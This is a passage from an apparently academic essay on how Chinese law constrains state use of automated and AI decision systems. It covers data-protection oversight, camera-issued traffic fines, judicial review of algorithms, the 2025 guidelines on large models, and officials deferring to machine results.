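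Under Article 70, a procuratorate, certain consumer organisations or a body chosen by the CAC can bring public-interest litigation if unlawful handling of personal information harms many people. Horsley understood the equivalent article in the law's first draft to cover administrative organs as well as private bodies. A camera network that scanned a whole city without legal authority would be an obvious target for such a suit. But procuratorates rely on the police for the criminal cases they prosecute, so they may be reluctant to sue the police.

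Wang Xixin reports that no citizen in China has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision, which fits Hunter Dorwart's remark in 2023 that nobody had enforced the PIPL's provisions on such decisions. But Wang's statement does not cover procuratorates or corrections within government. An order under Article 68 can go from one office to another without a court case or any public notice, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't show how often superiors intervene.

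In the best-known scandal, which Wang recounts, local authorities in Henan province turned people's health codes red in 2022 because those people were planning to protest over a banking fraud. The red codes restricted their movement and kept them away from the demonstration. Despite a public outcry, only a few low-ranking officials were demoted. Wang thinks the affair left the impression that the PIPL had little power over the state.

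This should have been an easy case legally, because controlling an epidemic is a statutory duty and stopping bank customers from protesting has nothing to do with it. The authorities' conduct was indefensible whether a duty needs a specific power or only a general description. Better definitions would not have helped the protesters much, because they had no one able and willing to act against the people who gave the orders.

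By early 2021, according to Horsley, China had prosecuted individual government staff, including police officers, for leaking or illegally selling private information. Officers who sell records act against the state organ that employs them as well as the public, so the organ has its own reasons to support a prosecution. It has much less reason to expose a surveillance system that it chose and still wants to use.

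Scholars differ on how much of this the law itself needs to fix. Wang Liming, in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, a presentation on the newly passed PIPL, called its rules systematic and complete and noted that they cover state organs as well as companies. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, considered the PIPL a cornerstone of public law in the digital age, but added that how far it limits public power would depend on implementation.

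Liu Shaoyu (2023), a CASS researcher, was more critical in *数字政府建设中个人信息保护的风险规制路径*. Liu argued that putting the public and private sectors under one law was largely declaratory and gave public bodies too little guidance. Liu wanted separate rules for public bodies, based on the risks of each activity, with an independent regulator as one of the tools. In *国家机关处理个人信息的隐私保护研究*, Zhu Chengbin and Cao Wenbing (2022) also called for special rules on state organs' privacy duties, because Chinese law had protected privacy mainly through private law.

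The legislature did not adopt Zhou Hanhua's proposal for a new data agency when it passed the PIPL. Yuan Shangxun (2025), in *中国における個人情報保護の監督体制に関する一考察*, argues that because there is no dedicated authority, nobody independent oversees the supervisors, and they tend to put data protection behind their other work. In Yuan's account, departments also apply the law differently, and their responsibilities overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Yuan contrasts this with the European Union, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority, and with South Korea, the first country in East Asia to create a data protection supervisor.

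A new agency would at least not have to choose between data protection and catching suspects. To restrain the police, it would also need the power to inspect their systems and order a ministry to stop using one. If it could only inspect, it would have to ask the police's own superiors to act on any violations it found.

Horsley suggested a more modest step that does not depend on a new agency. State organs would publish their compliance audits and detailed rules on the personal data they handle, including the legal basis for handling it, the purpose and why the handling is necessary. A police force, for example, would then have to name the law that lets it match faces before anyone took it to court.

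## Relying on administrative procedure and the courts

Many administrative lawyers would limit the state's use of AI through the rules that already bind officials. An administrative organ needs legal authority to act. Before punishing someone, it must tell them what it thinks they did, listen to their answer and give reasons, and a court can review the result. These duties apply no matter who built the software, so they avoid the trouble that the Scholars' Draft has with providers and users.

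But the duties assume an official who can listen and change a decision. Hu Minjie wrote in 2019 that automated administration mixes the separate steps of a procedure into an algorithm, which then produces a result (quoted in Yu Lingyun, *交警非现场执法的规范构建*, 2021). Tang Anran (2025) cites a 2020 article by Zhang Linghan, who later worked on the Scholars' Draft, for a similar concern that algorithms shorten the process and leave the citizen knowing much less than the administrative organ.

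### Grades of automation

Ma Yanxin's 2019 scale, which Hu Minjie (2019) cites in *自动化行政的法律控制*, has four grades of automation. From lowest to highest, they are software that assists an official, partial automation, full automation by a system that cannot exercise discretion, and full automation by one that can. Discretion here means a legal power to choose between outcomes, such as fines of different sizes. Shi Lidong (2022) reported in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* that China had not yet put the fourth grade into practice.

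Scholars have mostly relied on ordinary procedure for the lower grades of automation. Shi reports that Ma and others saw little risk of machines controlling people at these grades because a human could still review the result. For the upper grades, scholars also ask who authorised the machine to decide.

Zha Yunfei gives a strict answer, which Fu Chuangyu (2025) reports in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*. Full automation needs specific legal authorisation and should not extend to discretion. German law has a similar general rule. Zha's reason is that a machine calculates correlations from past cases, whereas discretion calls for a causal judgment about what will follow. Fu replies that human officials who apply standard penalty scales can also neglect the individual case, and that separate legislation for every automated act would be slow and costly. Fu would instead match the requirement to the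 type of system:

| What the system does | Example | What Fu requires |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a rule that leaves no choice | A fine for driving on a day when the plate number is barred | Notice and consent |
| Finishes a decision after officials have settled the hard question | Instant residence registration in Shenzhen for people already certified as "high-level talent" | Notice and consent |
| Applies the organ's own rules on interpretation or discretion | Health codes | Legal authorisation, which may come from an official interpretation of existing law |
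| Learns from data how to decide | A possible future system for setting fines | A law that specifies the purpose, conditions and method |

Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, argues that the approval a system needs depends on whether it goes beyond the power the law has granted. If it does not, the agency can review and introduce the system itself. If it replaces officials and confers benefits, the people affected must consent. If it replaces officials and imposes burdens, it needs new authorisation in the legislation that created the power. Li would therefore probably require new authorisation for a system that fines drivers on its own, while Fu could accept the driver's consent for a simple offence.

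Fu's own evidence shows that consent is a weak basis for a fine. One driver used a self-service machine because the queue at the police counter was long, then complained about having no chance to answer the accusation. Fu therefore wants consent to be informed and specific to the decision, and would treat an automated decision as void if it needed consent but lacked it. Courts have been more lenient. In one case, a police system marked a car as due for scrapping, and Shenzhen's vehicle office cancelled its plates without notifying the owner. The court called this a minor procedural breach.

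### A fine from a camera

At about 7.13 a.m. on 24 February 2025, a camera in Shanghai photographed a car from Nantong, in neighbouring Jiangsu province, entering a tunnel that was closed to out-of-town cars from 7 a.m. The police texted the driver on 27 February, who dealt with the offence online the next day. The driver then asked the Putuo District government to cancel the penalty through administrative reconsideration, a review within government. The driver said that they had followed a navigation app and that slow traffic had prevented them from leaving the restricted section in time.

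Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, governs camera evidence. Yu explains that it adopted the core of earlier rules for traffic police: equipment must meet technical standards, stand in a sensible place and have clear signs, and the police must publish its location. The agency must also review each record, and may not use one as evidence unless it has passed that review. It must inform the person promptly and make it easy for them to respond. Li points out that the article covers gathering evidence but not automatic penalties.

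Ministry of Public Security rules of 2020 give the police five days after entering a record to notify the driver or owner. Yu thinks this is too slow when the driver could still stop the offence. Under the Road Traffic Safety Law, for example, a driver who moves an illegally parked car at once after an oral warning does not pay a fine. But courts have accepted a roadside sign as the warning, so a driver can be liable after a few minutes without hearing from an officer. Yu thinks this protects drivers less than an officer on the street would.

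Yu proposes two messages. The first would go out almost as soon as the camera recorded the car, and the system would drop the case if the driver left within a reasonable time. The second would be the formal notice, sent after a human check. A 2024 dispute before the Minhang District government in Shanghai shows why the system must also drop the case. The driver received a text in the same minute as the recorded offence and claimed to have moved the car immediately. The police still fined the driver 200 yuan (about $28) three weeks later.

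How a driver can use the right to be heard depends on the procedure that follows the notice. For fines of up to 200 yuan, the driver can accept the penalty through an app or a self-service platform. A driver who disputes the penalty can stop the online process, which returns the case to human officers. Heavier penalties go through the ordinary procedure from the start. According to Yu, the platform has no option for reducing or waiving a penalty, so a person would need to consider the Nantong driver's explanation about traffic. Yu found that such explanations rarely succeed even when human judges hear them. Drivers who say that someone has copied their number plate often have to prove it themselves.

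The police must also give the driver reasons. In a case from Wenling, in Zhejiang province, the court found the procedure lawful because the platform had shown the driver the facts, the penalty, the legal basis and the available remedies. Shi found worse examples. Some automated decisions identified the offence only by a code, and others gave no reason at all. A driver may be able to find the right rule from a code, but will not learn from it why the police rejected an excuse.

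Scholars also disagree about whether penalties should change when cameras detect the offences. Ma argued that legislators set fines without considering how likely an offender was to be caught, so near-constant detection makes the old amounts too harsh. Ma suggested enforcing less intensively or adjusting the fines. Yu objected that running a red light does the same harm whether an officer or a camera sees it. Yu would keep the fines but generally not use cameras to enforce against harmless offences, or would let first offenders off.

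### What a court can examine

Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a court asks whether the main evidence is sufficient, whether the administrative agency applied the right law and followed the required procedure, and whether it exceeded or abused its powers. The court can also overturn an act that is manifestly unreasonable. The agency has to prove that its act was lawful.

Yu reports that courts generally refuse to hear a driver's challenge to a camera record alone, because they treat the record as a step toward the penalty decision. The driver must wait for that decision, and to get one on the platform, the driver has to accept the penalty first. A court in Nanyang, Henan province, confirmed in 2018 that a driver who pays can still sue.

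Judges then check the photographs, the signs and the equipment's test certificate. They usually cancel a fine if the images do not clearly establish the offence, but tolerate smaller defects such as a missing device number. One court in Heilongjiang province held that a valid certificate was enough without maintenance records. Yu disagrees, arguing that the police should have to produce the equipment's latest maintenance and test records if a driver challenges it.

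The courts can catch a fault in the software if it shows in the decision. In Zhuhai, Guangdong province, local legislation set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who blocked traffic by failing to move their cars after an accident. The provincial police platform always entered 500 yuan, and officers could not issue a penalty without it, so every fine was the maximum. A court ruled one such fine unlawful because the police had not considered all the relevant circumstances.

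A ruling like this does not necessarily change the software. The Road Traffic Safety Law forbids adding conditions for issuing a vehicle's inspection certificate, but the Ministry of Public Security's system would not print the certificate until the owner had cleared any outstanding traffic offences. Shi found that courts repeatedly ruled against local police, who reported the problem to higher authorities without success. Some police could not carry out the judgments because the system still would not print the certificate.

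Shi would therefore make the government body that designed or runs a faulty system the defendant. If a claimant sued only the local police, the judge would tell the claimant that another body was responsible. Shi would also let courts replace any automated decision with their own. They can now do this mainly when a penalty is manifestly unreasonable or an amount of money is wrong. Changing the defendant seems more useful for the inspection cases, where the claimants had already won and the losing party could not change the system.

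Much of what police do with AI never reaches an administrative court. The Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, generally binding rules and internal personnel decisions. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the law also excludes preparatory and internal acts, and acts of the police and state security organs that the Criminal Procedure Law expressly authorises. Someone the police fine after a face match can sue, but a suspect whom detectives detain after the same match generally has to complain to the procuratorate or contest the evidence in the criminal case.

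Police databases often fall within these exclusions. Shi describes courts refusing claims over database entries because the entry was an internal act or the case was criminal. Such entries can do serious harm outside the police. In Zhaotong, Yunnan province, the police listed Wang Li as a drug user after someone else used Wang's identity. They later deleted the entry, but other police systems had already copied it. Wang could not get a residence permit and lost a driving licence. The local police asked their superiors three times to correct the data, without success.

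### Reviewing the algorithm

Courts have been cautious about examining the technology itself. When a driver named He Kai sued Shanghai's Huangpu traffic police, the two sides argued over the technical principles of the equipment. The judges could not settle the argument and did not want to call an expert witness. According to Yu, they set three tests instead:

1. Did the system go through adequate study and testing before use?
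2. Does it have an obvious logical or scientific fault that the organ cannot explain?
3. Since its launch, have so many people objected or sued that there is reasonable doubt about its soundness?

Yu thinks judges have mostly handled technical disputes well, and would let them decide when to call an expert. Fu describes the judges' attitude as professional respect for the system. Judges without technical training can apply the three tests, but the second catches only obvious errors. The third depends on other people's complaints, which a single driver would struggle to count unless the police disclosed them.

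A machine-learning system decides individual cases, but it also in effect makes a rule for everyone it assesses. Tang therefore argues that courts should go further and examine whether that rule fairly balances official power and individual rights. Lawyers call this substantive due process, and Tang notes that they have often neglected it for fear that judges would take over the legislature's work.

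Chinese procedure makes Tang's proposal difficult. A person who challenges a decision can also ask the court to examine certain low-ranking official documents behind it, but not State Council regulations or ministry rules. A written penalty scale might qualify, but a trained model has no comparable text, so courts would probably need new legislation or a very broad reading of the existing law to examine one.

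Other scholars would control the algorithm before a dispute reaches court. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, distinguishes algorithms that translate legal rules into code from self-learning algorithms. A private programmer can change a rule's meaning while coding it, so Wang would regulate who does the translation, how clear the original rule must be and how open the process is. Wang would require public involvement and scientific checks for self-learning algorithms. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, proposes testing, human verification, explanations and audit trails. Shi also credits Zhang Linghan with work on explanation rights, impact assessments and audits.

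Reviewing only the decision worked in Zhuhai because the fixed amount was visible in the fine. It would work less well for the subsidy applicant if the scoring model were biased. A single refusal would look the same whether or not the model routinely gave lower scores to people from a certain district, so a court would need test results or records of other decisions to detect the bias. Audits and assessments could provide this evidence, even if the court still formally ruled on only the one refusal.

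### The guidelines on large models

The CAC and the NDRC's joint October 2025 guidelines on large AI models allow departments to try the models in public services, social governance, office work and decision support. According to CSET, the guidelines encourage uses ranging from better surveillance to drafting immediate replies to residents' questions.

The text describes itself mainly as a work orientation and basic reference, so it would be hard for a citizen to base a lawsuit on it. *China Releases Guidelines to Direct the Implementation of AI in Government Work* (2025), from the People's Government of Hunan Province, reproduces an official summary that describes several limits. Departments must define how they may use a model and the limits of that use, and keep it in a supporting role because models can invent information. Staff must not enter state secrets, work secrets or sensitive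 information into models outside the classified system. Departments should also evaluate the models over time and avoid "digital formalism", meaning technology that adds work instead of reducing it.

Reusing higher governments' models and computing power, as advised, could prevent waste and help small offices that could not test a model properly. But Wang Xixin had warned earlier in 2025 that digital platforms redistribute power between levels of government. The inspection cases show the danger of this, since a county using its province's model might be unable to correct it even after losing in court.

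Liu Qichuan's *自动化行政中程序性权利的保护范式* (2026), published three months after the guidelines, addresses automated administration in general. Liu argues that building people's procedural rights into software makes those rights depend on the technology, that requiring the same procedure for humans and machines ignores technical differences, and that protecting rights stage by stage fragments them. Liu favours protecting them throughout the whole process. The first criticism applies to any department that treats a well-designed system as a substitute for a hearing.

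Fu had considered large models a few months before the guidelines. The Chinese model DeepSeek, given the facts of an environmental case from Gansu province, proposed a fine close to the one officials had imposed. Fu still wanted detailed legislation before such a model could decide alone. This requirement, Fu's strictest, does not apply if the model only assists an official, as the guidelines envisage, so the limit depends on whether the official really makes the decision.

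### Officials who defer to the system

Article 69 of the Scholars' Draft would make AI decisions "reference only", and Article 41 already requires agencies to review camera records. Shi doubts that this kind of human involvement is enough. In traffic cases, officers rely heavily on the equipment and often ignore a driver's explanation or check it only as a formality. Yu adds that police forces have so many records that they use auxiliary staff to sort and verify them. In *交警利用电子抓拍设备进行非现场执法的风险与防范* (2024), Pan Xinxin also treats over-reliance on the equipment as a main reason errors go uncorrected.

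Some officers could not overrule the system even if they wanted to. Shi cites figures from 2017 for Shenzhen's Futian district, where officers used 70 systems, only 10 of which the district police had built. The rest came from the city, the province or the ministry, and local officers generally could not change their settings.

Officials also have reasons not to depart from a machine's result. The government has promoted automated systems partly to restrain officials' discretion and make penalties uniform. Shi writes that when a machine and an official disagreed, the machine's result was usually given greater weight. An official who departs from it may therefore appear to be using the discretion that the system was meant to restrain.

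Shi's main remedy is to reverse this priority, so that a human decision prevails over the machine's. Officials would have to investigate facts the system had missed, as German law requires. The software would include an "other" option and space for written reasons, and local officers would have the power to correct it. Logs and reports to superiors would discourage favouritism. Officials would take over a case from the system when the person concerned objected, the system failed or an official thought it necessary.

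Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, also expects officials to grow dependent on systems that recommend how to use discretion. Liu Xing proposes legislation to limit where government agencies may use these systems, then procedures for communicating with the public and dividing work between officials and software. Pan proposes regular third-party inspections of traffic cameras.

Officials need not defer to software. Fu cites environmental officials in Gansu who adjust the fine their software calculates based on whether the business is small and whether it has repaired the damage. Officials setting an environmental penalty have time to consider such questions, but someone checking thousands of traffic photographs may have only seconds for each. Fu also relies on a review that begins when a person objects. This would focus officials' time on disputed cases but miss people who did not know that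 a system had made a mistake.

Yu expects the routine human check of traffic records to disappear once systems can filter out nearly all errors themselves. The Shanghai traffic police's plan for a 2026 upgrade moves in that direction by calling for AI to identify offences automatically, partly to reduce human interference. Article 41 requires the organ to review each record, and Shi takes this to mean review by a person. If courts agree, they could ask the police how long reviewers spent on each of the system's records and how many they rejected.
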